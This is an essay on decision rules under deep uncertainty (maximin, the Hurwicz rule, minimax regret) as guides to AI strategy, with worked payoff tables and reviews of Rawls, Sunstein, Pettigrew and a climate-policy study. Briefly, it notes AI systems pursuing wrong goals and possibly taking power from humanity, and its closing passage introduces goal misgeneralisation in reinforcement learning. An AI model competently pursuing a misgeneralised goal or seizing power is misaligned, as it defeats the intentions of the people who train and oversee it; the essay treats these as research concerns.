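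The sum is correct, but it leaves out that leverage also raises the value of what the author could have done instead. If the alternative is direct work that pays off at once and does three times as much good if AI comes early (the figure from Multiplier), its expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, where 1 is its value in the later futures. The book then has to be worth 1.75 times as much as the direct work in those later futures, compared with 1.25 times without leverage. With a 50% chance of early arrival, closer to Greenblatt's view (though he was forecasting a somewhat earlier milestone), it has to be worth four times as much. Ord acknowledges that neglectedness can matter more than the chance of being late, but replies that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off,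 it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines. An unusually good author might therefore still do more good by writing the book, even if it has to be worth four times as much as the direct work.

Ord also recommends thinking about the whole portfolio of work, not only one's own part. Expected value favours variety because returns diminish and because people differ in what they are good at, not for its own sake. If returns were constant, dividing the money between the near-term push and the long-run build would score 56 on the short-leaning forecast, halfway between their separate scores, and putting everything into the push would do better. Because returns diminish, the split scores 60.5. Delaney notes that two people with identical timelines should often do different things: a senior official might work on the next two years and a school student on the next twenty.

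Under this rule, new people and money should go wherever they would do the most expected good, given what everyone else is already doing. Some of the disagreement between Ord and Greenblatt may therefore be about how work is currently divided. If most of the field is already preparing for the next three years, the next researcher may do more good on slower work, even if Greenblatt is right about the probabilities. Ord says he is not sure how the effort is divided, because it is hard to see all the work being done, and Delaney suggests that somebody should try to measure it.

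## Guard against the worst case: maximin and the Hurwicz rule

A planner who has no probabilities can still compare payoffs. The simplest way is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed around 1950. The planner finds the worst payoff each option could have, and chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. In symbols, this means picking the c that maximises

min over s of w(c, s)

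In the example table, the worst payoffs are 10 for the near-term push, 5 for the long-run build, 15 for the split and 30 for the slowdown, so maximin picks the slowdown. Every option does worst when alignment is hard, the push if AI comes late and the other three if it comes early, so the payoffs when alignment is tractable don't affect the choice.

Maximin needs very little information. The planner only has to rank the payoffs, without saying how much better one is than another. That helps when the numbers are rough, but it also means that the size of a gap never matters. If the slowdown were not available, an option that paid 16 in every scenario would beat the split, which pays 75, 15, 80 and 40, for the sake of one extra point in one scenario. Anyone who lived this way would hardly leave the house. The rule's more careful defenders therefore recommend it only in certain conditions. (Critics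 of info-gap, a later rule from engineering, say that it is maximin in disguise.)

### Rawls and Gardiner

The best-known conditions come from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it, and argued that they would reason by maximin. He thought the rule was plausible when:

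- the chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them
- the chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls said that these features work best in combination, and he called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Later, in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he called the maximin standard for a fair distribution and the maximin rule for uncertain choices "two very different things", and defended the standard without relying on the rule. An objection to maximin for choosing AI strategy therefore need not apply to Rawls's theory of justice.

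The precautionary principle is the loose idea that governments should act against serious threats before the science is settled. In *A core precautionary principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) uses Rawls's three conditions to make it precise. He argues that governments should take precautions against the worst case when those conditions hold and the threat is credible. In his example, you choose between two gambles with unknown odds. In one you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the other you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose the $50 gamble, as maximin recommends, because an extra $50 is not worth any unknown chance of being shot.

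Gardiner thought climate change met all three conditions. The climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He said much the same about genetically modified crops, an example that looks weaker now. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes even the environmental cases. It argues that several separate precautionary practices match people's intuitions about these cases better than his single principle does.

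### Tokson's case for AI

The law professor Matthew Tokson applies this reasoning to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), which responds to the argument in *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to base policy on. He argues that AI is a "prime example" of a technology that calls for maximin, because nobody knows how it will develop and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. By his account, a majority of AI experts in a recent survey put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He wanted meaningful regulation immediately, and described SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as a small step towards it.

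A longer article, Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI's benefits are as uncertain as its harms, so uncertainty alone can't be a reason to leave the technology unregulated. It also gives four replies to the complaint that maximin would throw those benefits away:

- Many of the benefits bring harms with them, such as growth that puts people out of work, and regulation need not mean a ban.
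- Avoiding extinction can be worth giving up enormous gains, because human life is already very valuable and people will keep innovating without super-capable AI.
- If an asteroid or a deadly pandemic threatened humanity and AI could help, regulators could relax the rules.
- There is a moral duty to err on the side of caution, and later generations will still be able to speed up if they want to.

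The last reply is the most persuasive, because extinction, unlike a delay, is irreversible. The emergency reply is weaker, because relaxed rules may not produce a useful AI system before the asteroid arrives. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they don't think a small gain in preparedness could justify having no regulation.

The remark about bans fits badly with maximin. If only the worst case counts, a government should keep tightening the rules as long as each step improves the worst case, however much it worsens the others. Arbel and colleagues sensibly ask whether more regulation is justified on the margin, but answering that means weighing the harm to those other cases, which maximin ignores.

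Tokson's argument also has trouble with Rawls's condition about probabilities. The second half of his article defends the experts' estimates by citing historical evidence about each step towards extinction: machines already outperform people at chess and Go, existing AI systems have pursued the wrong goals, and humans have wiped out many less capable species. If the estimates are that good, the planner has probabilities and does not need maximin. A 10% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of regulation on expected value alone, so Tokson makes a better case for regulating AI than for using maximin to decide how.

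Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, draws the opposite policy conclusion from the same uncertainty. She argues that regulators cannot prevent harms nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns about the technology. She prefers rules for particular uses, together with redress and insurance. This approach is reasonable when there are survivors to compensate and someone is able to pay, but the cases that worry Tokson most don't meet those conditions.

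### Sunstein's objections and replies

In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) calls the rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", because it would probably make people worse off, but he describes four situations in which it is attractive. In one, the worst case is bad and fairly likely, and in another it is unlikely but extremely bad. Expected value may well recommend the same precautions in both. The third is a "fat-tailed" risk, in which very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones, and the fourth is Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty.

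He returned to that situation in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), using AI as one of his examples, and considered four objections, from weakest to strongest.

The weakest objection is that maximin is trivial. If a society can remove a possible catastrophe with almost no sacrifice, it obviously should, and no one needs a decision rule to see that. Sunstein replies that real precautions seldom require so little. Strict climate policy, for example, could raise energy prices, unemployment and poverty. This answers the objection, but it also means that Rawls's condition about further gains usually fails. The question is then whether to follow maximin when it requires large sacrifices.

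Economists have objected more seriously that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi 1975) is the classic attack on Rawls along these lines. In Sunstein's illustration, option A almost certainly brings great wealth but has a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome, while option B offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin picks B, which seems absurd. But the example depends on known probabilities, and Sunstein is defending maximin for cases where there are none. He concedes that the objection has some force when people know a range of probabilities, such as a 0.02% to 0.05% chance of disaster.

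Other economists, including Milton Friedman, have followed Savage and denied that any case lacks probabilities. Sunstein agrees that an observer can infer probabilities from people's choices, but says an observer could also infer them from how his two Labradors react to a strange noise, and nobody would base policy on the dogs' estimates. He sees no good basis for saying whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Someone who agrees with Broome would still ask for a best guess, and Sunstein has shown only that this guess may be poor, which Broome already accepts.

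Sunstein thinks the most forceful objection is that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators often have past frequencies, or can at least give a range, and with a range they can sometimes decide by break-even analysis. He grants this, but says exotic cases do arise and we are living with some of them.

Planners probably know enough about AI to put at least a wide range on the probabilities, and using that range can change the result. Suppose the planner considers every forecast from the short-leaning to the long-leaning one, and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest values are 47 for the push, 50 for the build, 60.5 for the split and 47.5 for the slowdown, so the planner now chooses the split. The slowdown wins under ordinary maximin only because the planner ignores even these rough limits on the probabilities.

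### What maximin gives up

Sunstein thinks that a regulator without probabilities should ask how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what the regulator would give up by following maximin. Suppose one option could turn out anywhere from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15. Maximin picks the first because its worst case is better. That seems right if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but if it is a minor nuisance, the chance of 15 is surely worth more. To answer Sunstein's questions, the regulator has to judge how much outcomes differ, which maximin never requires.

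In the example table, if alignment is hard, the slowdown scores 15 points more than the split when AI comes early and 5 more when it comes late. If alignment is tractable, it scores 20 points less when AI comes early and 30 less when it comes late. Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on what the scores represent. If a score of 15 means that civilisation collapses and a score of 30 means that it survives in poor shape, the planner has a strong reason to choose the slowdown. If both scores represent bad but survivable outcomes, the reason is much weaker.

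Maximin can also use up a whole budget. Sunstein imagines a society with many possible catastrophes whose probabilities it doesn't know, and just as many lesser hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spent heavily to remove even one possible catastrophe, it might have nothing left for the hazards that will almost certainly hurt people. AI planners can miss this problem because their tables usually include only one source of catastrophe.

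He also warns about "miracles", where a technology has a small or unknown chance of an extraordinarily good result. If a very bad outcome can deserve attention even when we can't give it a probability, so can a very good one. He even thinks it reasonable to choose the option with the best possible payoff when the worst cases are about equally bad and the best cases differ greatly. But when a catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he favours strong protective measures and accepts that some will prove unnecessary.

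These miracles make Rawls's condition about further gains the hardest of the three to meet for AI. Gardiner could cite estimates of what cutting emissions would cost, but holding back AI would mean giving up medicines, scientific discoveries and income that nobody can yet describe. How much people care about such gains also depends on how comfortable they are. Sunstein notes that strict rules on genetically modified food might have deprived people in extreme poverty of cheap nutrition, and they had more reason than most to want something above the minimum.

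A defender of the slowdown can answer that it postpones AI's benefits without cancelling them. If those benefits would last for centuries, a ten-year delay is a small loss compared with extinction. That is a good answer for humanity as a whole, but not for someone who dies during those ten years of a disease that AI would have helped to cure. The answer also gets weaker the longer the slowdown lasts.

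Rawls's condition also requires a minimum that the chooser can be sure of. The slowdown's worst payoff in the table is 30, but a real agreement to slow AI could collapse because one country secretly broke it, after years of effort that could have gone into safety research. If that possibility lowered the slowdown's worst payoff below 15, the split would be the maximin choice.

### Is extinction the worst case?

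Tokson and his co-authors treat extinction as the disaster to avoid, but some futures could be worse than extinction. If so, maximin might not favour human survival.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew works out a closely related problem in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), which addresses people who think that improving the very long-run future is the most important thing we can do now. His simple model has four possible futures, measured in years of human life at an extremely high level of happiness. The probabilities are those he assumes if nobody intervenes.

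| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy, lasting a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | almost 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable, lasting a billion years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to one that works for a peaceful end to humanity and raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other outcomes change in proportion. Preventing extinction makes both long futures more likely, but the happy one starts out a hundred times as probable, so the expected value rises by about a billion happy years.

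Pettigrew then switches from expected value to Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which replaces the probability p of doing at least as well as a given outcome with a smaller number, here p^1.5. A person with this attitude would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species of bird about as highly as seeing 35 for certain, which is cautious but not strange. In the model, the weight on the happy future falls to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable one rises to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future now counts for nearly five times as much as the happy one, so under this theory it is better to give to the charity that hastens extinction.

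Maximin is far more cautious than this, but it would not rank either charity in Pettigrew's model above the other, because both leave the miserable future possible and so have the same worst case. If some option could guarantee extinction, maximin would recommend it over survival, however unlikely the miserable future was.

Pettigrew stays neutral on what to conclude and expects many readers to reject one of the assumptions. The result holds whatever the background chance of extinction, but it depends on other parts of the model. If art, knowledge and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, the person in the bird example would prefer to prevent extinction. Someone slightly more cautious, with p^1.6 in place of p^1.5, would still not prefer to prevent extinction if those achievements made the happy future eight times as good.

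He also argues that even people who like taking risks should choose cautiously here. Suppose the leader of a roped group of eight climbers must decide, without consulting the others, whether to cross a dangerous stretch where one fall would injure them all. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back if three of the eight would want to, which suggests that people deciding for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Mogensen (2022) explains in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak goes further, making strong risk avoidance the default for moral decisions, especially those that mostly affect future people.

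Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) object to each part of this in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. They think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent better explains the climbing case. They add that present choices affect which people will exist and how cautious they will be, so it may be impossible to defer to the attitudes of future people. In one of their examples, parents choose between having a child early and waiting. If they have the child early, it will be cautious and would have preferred them to wait. If they wait, they will have a bold child who would have preferred the gamble of being born early.

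Their most practical reply is to accept the caution but deny that it supports extinction. People who fear a long miserable future can work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. For any given cut in the chance of that future, shifting the probability to a better future is preferable to shifting it to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. The realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as war or a reckless race to build advanced AI, could also make a miserable future more likely, since AI might take power from humanity without killing everyone.

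This seems right about policy, but it is not a good defense of maximin. A planner who uses the rule still has to decide which outcome is worst, and people disagree about that for AI. Suppose enforcing a worldwide slowdown required so much surveillance that it might entrench a permanent dictatorship. A planner who thought such a dictatorship worse than extinction would have to give the slowdown the lowest payoff in the table. Maximin would then reject the slowdown it now recommends because of one speculative scenario, without considering how likely that scenario is.

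In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that risk avoidance justifies precaution better than a dislike of unknown odds does. She also shows how to give worst cases extra weight without letting them alone decide the choice. Her approach needs probabilities, though, and many people turn to maximin because they have none.

### The Hurwicz rule

In February 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, proposed a softer rule for people without probabilities. The planner chooses a number alpha between 0 and 1 and scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs:

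H(c) = α × (best payoff of c) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff of c)

Alpha is the weight on the best payoff, so it measures optimism. (Some textbooks define it the other way round.) At 0 the rule is the same as maximin, and at 1 only the best payoff counts.

| Option | Worst payoff | Best payoff | Score, α = 0.2 | Score, α = 0.4 | Score, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term push | 10 | 90 | 26 | 42 | 74 |
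| Long-run build | 5 | 90 | 22 | 39 | 73 |
| Split | 15 | 80 | 28 | 41 | 67 |
| Slowdown | 30 | 55 | 35 | 40 | 50 |

The slowdown scores 30 + 25α and the push scores 10 + 80α, so they are equal when α = 20/55, or about 0.36. The slowdown scores highest below that value and the push scores highest above it, though the build ties with the push at α = 1. The split never scores highest, because it scores lower than the slowdown when α is below 0.375 and lower than the push when α is above 1/3, and those two ranges cover every possible value.

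The Hurwicz rule does give some weight to Sunstein's miracles. But the planner cannot use evidence about AI to set alpha, and if alpha is near 0.36, a small change in the planner's mood would switch the choice directly from the slowdown to the push, skipping the split.

### Why the middle payoffs matter

The split loses because its advantages are in the payoffs the rule leaves out. Suppose its payoffs rose from 75, 15, 80 and 40 to 80, 15, 80 and 80. It would then beat the push by 20 points in one late scenario and by 70 in the other, and lose by only 10 and 5 in the early ones. But its best payoff would still be 80 and its worst 15, so its Hurwicz score would stay the same and it would still never win.

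In a blog post, *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Pettigrew explains why Hurwicz ignored the payoffs between the best and the worst. Suppose option X pays 10 in two scenarios and 90 in a third, and option Y pays 90 in the first two and 10 in the third. Neither option distinguishes between the first two scenarios, so it seems harmless to merge them into one. X then pays 10 and 90, and Y pays 90 and 10. If the planner has no idea which scenario is likelier, the two options are equally good. Now consider an option that pays 10, 50 and 90. It is at least as good as one that pays 10, 10 and 90, which is X, and no better than one that pays 10, 90 and 90, which is Y with its payoffs reordered. All three options must therefore tie. Hurwicz proved more generally that, under these assumptions, options with the same best and worst payoffs are equally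 good. He and Kenneth Arrow later published a tidier version in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*.

The conclusion conflicts with dominance, even though each step seems reasonable. An option with payoffs of 10, 90 and 90 is never worse than one with payoffs of 10, 10 and 90 and is sometimes much better, yet the rule ranks them equally. Maximin does too, because it uses only the worst payoff, 10. Planners can avoid this problem by removing dominated options first, but that would not help the improved split, which does not dominate the push.

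Pettigrew and Johan Gustafsson, who noticed the conflict independently, both blame the assumption about merging scenarios. In a follow-up, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), Pettigrew drops that assumption and weights every payoff by its rank, from worst to best. If the planner puts a weight of 0.4 on each option's worst payoff and 0.2 on each of the other three, the split scores 45, the build and the slowdown score 42 each, and the push scores 38. A fairly pessimistic planner who counts all the payoffs can therefore choose the split.

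Without that assumption, the answer can depend on how finely the planner divides the scenarios. With equal weights on every payoff, the split scores highest in the original table, at 52.5. If the planner divides "early and hard" into four narrower scenarios with the same payoffs, the slowdown wins by 38.6 to 36.4.

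## Minimise the largest regret

Leonard Savage, whose theorem provides the usual argument for expected value, also proposed the best-known alternative to maximin. As Dominitz and Manski recount, he reviewed Wald's book on decision theory in 1951 and criticised maximin as too pessimistic, because it considers only the worst cases. His own rule uses regret, the shortfall from the best payoff on the list in the same scenario. In symbols, the regret of option c in scenario s is

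R(c, s) = [max over d of w(d, s)] − w(c, s)

Here d runs through every option on the list, including c itself, so regret is never negative. Minimax regret picks the c that minimises

max over s of R(c, s)

Regret here means the size of these gaps, whether or not the planner feels anything about them. The rule uses only the largest gap for each option, whereas minimising the average gap would be equivalent to maximising expected value.

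Subtracting each payoff in the example table from the best in its column (90, 30, 90 and 60) gives the regrets.

| Option | Early and tractable | Early and hard | Late and tractable | Late and hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term push | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Long-run build | 40 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Split | 15 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Slowdown | 35 | 0 | 40 | 15 | 40 |

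Minimax regret picks the split. The split is not the best option in any scenario, but it is never more than 20 points behind the best, while each of the other options is at least 40 points behind in some scenario.

### How the rule differs from maximin

Maximin picked the slowdown based on the scenario where AI comes early and alignment is hard, which is where the planner's choice makes the least difference. None of the four options has its largest regret in that scenario.

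Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a main reason to prefer regret. If everything goes badly in one disaster scenario whatever the planner does, maximin will choose the option that is slightly less bad there, even if it is much worse everywhere else. In their example from British energy planning, nobody knows how many homes will switch to hydrogen heating, and the switch would be expensive. A worst-case rule for deciding how many power stations to build would depend heavily on the cost of hydrogen pipes, which the power stations do not affect. Regret removes any cost that is the same for every option. For the same reason, the discovery imagined earlier, which helped every option equally but changed the maximin choice, would leave every regret unchanged.

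Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Minimising the average cost, which requires knowing that the scenarios are equally likely, would give 0.325. In this very simple test, minimax regret therefore avoided most of the extra cost of the worst-case rule.

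Unlike maximin, minimax regret needs more than a ranking of the payoffs, because the planner has to compare the sizes of shortfalls in different scenarios. In the table, the build's 40-point shortfall when AI comes early and alignment is tractable counts for more than its 25-point shortfall when AI comes early and alignment is hard. If the second shortfall is the difference between survival and extinction, the planner needs to rescale the payoffs before using the rule.

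Public bodies like minimax regret partly because it gives them a fixed procedure that doesn't require probabilities. A government choosing between companies' projects can be accused of favouritism if its officials pick the probabilities. Britain's National Grid has used the rule, under the name "least worst regret", to decide which parts of the electricity network to reinforce.

### Dividing a budget

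Diminishing returns favour the split in the table, but minimax regret can recommend dividing a budget even without them. Manski showed this for a planner who can give one medical treatment to some patients and another to the rest.

Suppose a planner puts a share x of the budget into the near-term push and the remainder into the long-run build, with constant returns to both. In one scenario the push beats the build by a, and in the other it loses by b. The planner's regret is then (1 − x)a in the first scenario, because too little went into the push, and xb in the second, because too much did. Raising x lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

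(1 − x)a = xb, which gives x = a/(a + b)

For the two tractable scenarios, a is 90 − 50 = 40 and b is 90 − 60 = 30. The planner should therefore put 4/7 of the budget, about 57%, into the push. The regret is then about 17 in both scenarios, whereas the largest regret is 30 if the whole budget goes into the push and 40 if it all goes into the build.

In Manski's medical version, the planner knows only a range for each treatment's average result. The share of patients given treatment B is the most B could beat A by, divided by the sum of that figure and the most A could beat B by. Giving everyone A avoids any loss if A is better, but risks the full loss if B is better. Dividing the patients guarantees that some get the worse treatment, but reduces the most that either error could lose. Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket.

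A planner who maximises expected value with constant returns puts the whole budget into one option. Let p be the probability of early arrival, given that alignment is tractable. Moving the whole budget from the build to the push gains 40 with probability p and loses 30 otherwise, an average gain of 70p − 30. The planner should put everything into the push if p is above 3/7 (about 43%) and everything into the build if p is below it. If the forecast of p rose from 42% to 44%, the planner would move the entire budget.

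Although that looks reckless, a defender of expected value can reply that the choice hardly matters near the threshold, because the two options have almost the same expected value there. At 44%, the push is ahead by less than one point. Manski's division can lose much more when the planner knows something about the probabilities. If early arrival is 90% likely, putting everything into the push has an expected value of 87, while the 4/7 division yields about 73 in either scenario.

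With only these two scenarios, maximin would also give 4/7, because the best payoff is 90 in both, which means the scenario with the lowest payoff also has the largest regret. The rules differ when the planner considers all four scenarios. Under maximin, the planner puts 11/13 of the budget, about 85%, into the push, mostly to raise the very low payoff when AI comes early and alignment is hard. Under minimax regret, the planner puts in 4/9, about 44%. This balances the push's 40-point advantage when AI comes early and alignment is tractable against its 50-point disadvantage when AI comes late and alignment is hard.

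The other two scenarios don't affect the 4/9, which would stay the same even if their payoffs changed somewhat. Anderson and Zachary prove a more general result. Under fairly mild conditions, when a planner sets n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice, however many the planner lists. They warn that a planner who adopts the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

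### Dependence on the menu

The main objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two options can depend on a third option that nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds an emergency halt to the example, a complete stop to the development of advanced AI, with invented payoffs of 20, 60, 10 and 20. The halt does badly except when AI comes early and alignment is hard. In that case it raises the best payoff from 30 to 60, which adds 30 to the regret of every other option. The split's largest regret rises from 20 to 45, while the slowdown's stays at 40. The planner therefore switches from the split to the slowdown, although the halt has a largest regret of 80 and comes last.

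Adding a different option can produce a different winner. In the last two rows below, the extra option has a very large payoff in one scenario and none in the others.

| Extra option (invented payoffs) | Push | Build | Split | Slowdown | Extra option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | 20 | 40 | – | Split |
| Emergency halt (20, 60, 10, 20) | 50 | 55 | 45 | 40 | 80 | Slowdown |
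| Long shot on early and tractable (130, 0, 0, 0) | 50 | 80 | 55 | 75 | 90 | Push |
| Long shot on late and hard (0, 0, 0, 100) | 90 | 40 | 60 | 55 | 90 | Build |

Whoever draws up the list could therefore get any of the original four options recommended by adding at most one option that nobody will pick. Anderson and Zachary show that this always works for an option that is strictly the best in some scenario. They worry that firms bidding for public contracts could exploit this by submitting a decoy. An adviser who wanted a slowdown could do the same by getting the halt onto the list.

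Minimax regret violates a principle that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Expected value and maximin satisfy it because they score each option using only its own payoffs. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes the same point about maximin with a set of probabilities, where adding or removing options never changes the order of the rest.

The problem also affects planners who consider proposals separately. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, each of two identical projects costs 3 in one scenario, and leaving it out costs 4 in the other. A planner who considers either project by itself will approve it, because the largest regret is 3 with the project and 4 without it. For a planner who considers both together, the largest regret is 6 if both are approved, 8 if neither is, and 4 if just one is. Two departments deciding separately would therefore fund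 both projects where a single department would fund one, even though the projects do not affect each other.

Comparing options two at a time by minimax regret can even produce a cycle. Suppose that across three scenarios, option A pays 30, 10 and 0, option B pays 0, 30 and 10, and option C pays 10, 0 and 30. In pairwise comparisons, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A committee that eliminated options in pairs would get a result that depended on the order of the votes.

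Anderson and Zachary prove that if a rule ranks options by a continuous, non-decreasing function of their regrets and also satisfies independence, it must amount to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Any other way of using regret makes the ranking depend to some extent on the menu of options.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that an extra option can change the other options' regrets only if it beats all of them in some scenario. Anderson and Zachary report that the economist Jörg Stoye made this weaker kind of independence one of eight axioms that together imply minimax regret. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that the rule therefore cannot produce marketing's "decoy effect", in which shoppers like a product more when the shop also displays a slightly worse version of it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar condition to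 derive a version of the rule that stays consistent as the planner learns. However, this reply does not cover the halt or the long shots, because each is the best option in some scenario.

A defender can also deny that the halt is irrelevant. If it is a real possibility, choosing the split means giving up 45 points when AI comes early and alignment is hard, and the planner shouldn't ignore that loss. But this doesn't explain why the planner should switch to the slowdown. Whether or not a halt is possible, the slowdown beats the split by 15 points in that scenario and by 5 when AI is late and alignment is hard, and it loses by 20 and 30 in the other two.

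In *Actualist rationality* (2011), Manski rejects the demand for consistency between different menus. A planner wants to choose well from the actual list of options, so what the planner would have chosen from another list is irrelevant. This is reasonable when the list is fixed, as it may be for a doctor with two approved drugs. It is less convincing for AI strategy, where people disagree about which policies are possible. Two planners might agree on every payoff and both reject the halt, but still recommend different policies because only one thinks governments could carry out the halt. Planners who use the rule should at least run it with and without the options whose feasibility is disputed.

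The halt matters less if the planner can put even rough limits on the probabilities. The rule then becomes minimax expected regret, under which the planner calculates each option's average regret for every forecast in a set and picks the option whose highest average is lowest. If the set runs from the short-leaning to the long-leaning forecast, these highest averages are 14.5 for the split, 25 for the build, 27.5 for the slowdown and 28 for the push. Adding the halt raises them to 20.5 for the split, 31 for both the build and the push, and 33 for the slowdown. The planner still chooses the split, because the scenario in which the halt excels has a probability of only 10% to 20% under these forecasts.

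Another possible change is to measure each payoff against the median option in its scenario, since adding one extreme option cannot move the median very far. Anderson and Zachary say this makes the rule harder to manipulate. The split wins by this measure in the original table and still wins when the halt or either long shot is added. The drawback is that a dominated option can now affect the result by shifting the median.

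The menu also changes over time. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, ask whether a planner should still count options that earlier choices have closed off. Suppose the planner chooses the slowdown while a halt is possible, and negotiating the slowdown uses up the political support a halt needed. If the planner then drops the halt from the menu, the split becomes the best option again and the planner abandons the slowdown, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Keeping the halt on the menu prevents this reversal.

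Halpern and Leung prove that including such lost options when calculating regret always prevents reversals if no new information arrives. If it does, the planner's beliefs must also meet a certain condition. Many decision theorists think it irrational to care about options that are gone, and on that view planners who follow the rule will sometimes change course for no good reason.

### A study of climate policy

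Climate economists have used the rule on a problem that shares some features with AI strategy. They have many models of how emissions affect the climate and the economy, but no agreed probabilities for which is right. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) combined five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when it will be possible to remove more carbon dioxide than people emit, and five estimates of economic damage. Each of the 100 resulting model structures served as a scenario.

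For each structure, they calculated the path of emissions cuts with the highest expected welfare, which gave them 100 candidate policies. They then tested every policy in every structure, 10,000 combinations in all. A policy's regret in a structure is how much less welfare it produces than the policy designed for that structure. Some uncertainties within a structure, such as the exact strength of a known effect, have accepted probabilities, and the team averaged over those. They used regret only for uncertainty between structures.

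The policy that minimises the largest regret reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. Under the chosen policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C across the structures. Across all 10,000 combinations, it averages 2.6°C and reaches up to 5°C.

The rule favours rapid cuts because emitting too much leads to more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount causes, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. Most of the highest regrets occur in model structures where warming permanently slows economic growth, an effect that appears in only one of the five damage estimates. A planner who considered that estimate very unlikely would have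 good reason to question the result.

Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy that maximises expected welfare when all 100 structures are equally likely. It reaches zero emissions almost thirty years later than the minimax regret policy, and they attribute the difference to the change from expected value to regret. But the candidate with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050, which casts doubt on this explanation. Minimising average regret is the same as maximising expected value, here with equal probabilities, so this candidate and the later policy follow the same rule. They differ because the candidate had to come from the list of 100, while the team designed the other policy from scratch. The thirty-year gap therefore cannot be due to minimax regret alone. Among the 100 candidates, choosing by the largest regret instead of the average mainly makes net emissions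 turn negative soon after 2050 instead of several decades later.

The study has a good answer to the objection about menus. Its list already includes the best policy for each structure, within the study's limits on how quickly emissions can fall, so no additional policy could raise the standard for the others. An extra policy might win, but it could not change the ranking of the rest. AI planners could do the same by listing the best feasible response to each scenario if they knew it was coming. They would then have to decide whether an emergency halt was feasible before using the rule.

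The rest of the method would be harder for AI planners to copy. The climate study used published models that estimate welfare under a given policy, and nobody has comparable models of AI. The study also fixes each policy in advance, so it leaves out what policymakers might learn along the way. Such learning matters at least as much for AI as for climate.

### Regret in training AI systems

Researchers have also compared regret with expected value as a target for training AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by earning rewards in many simulated situations. It may learn a goal that happens to match the intended one in training, then competently pursue the wrong goal elsewhere, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse that should find the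 cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner.

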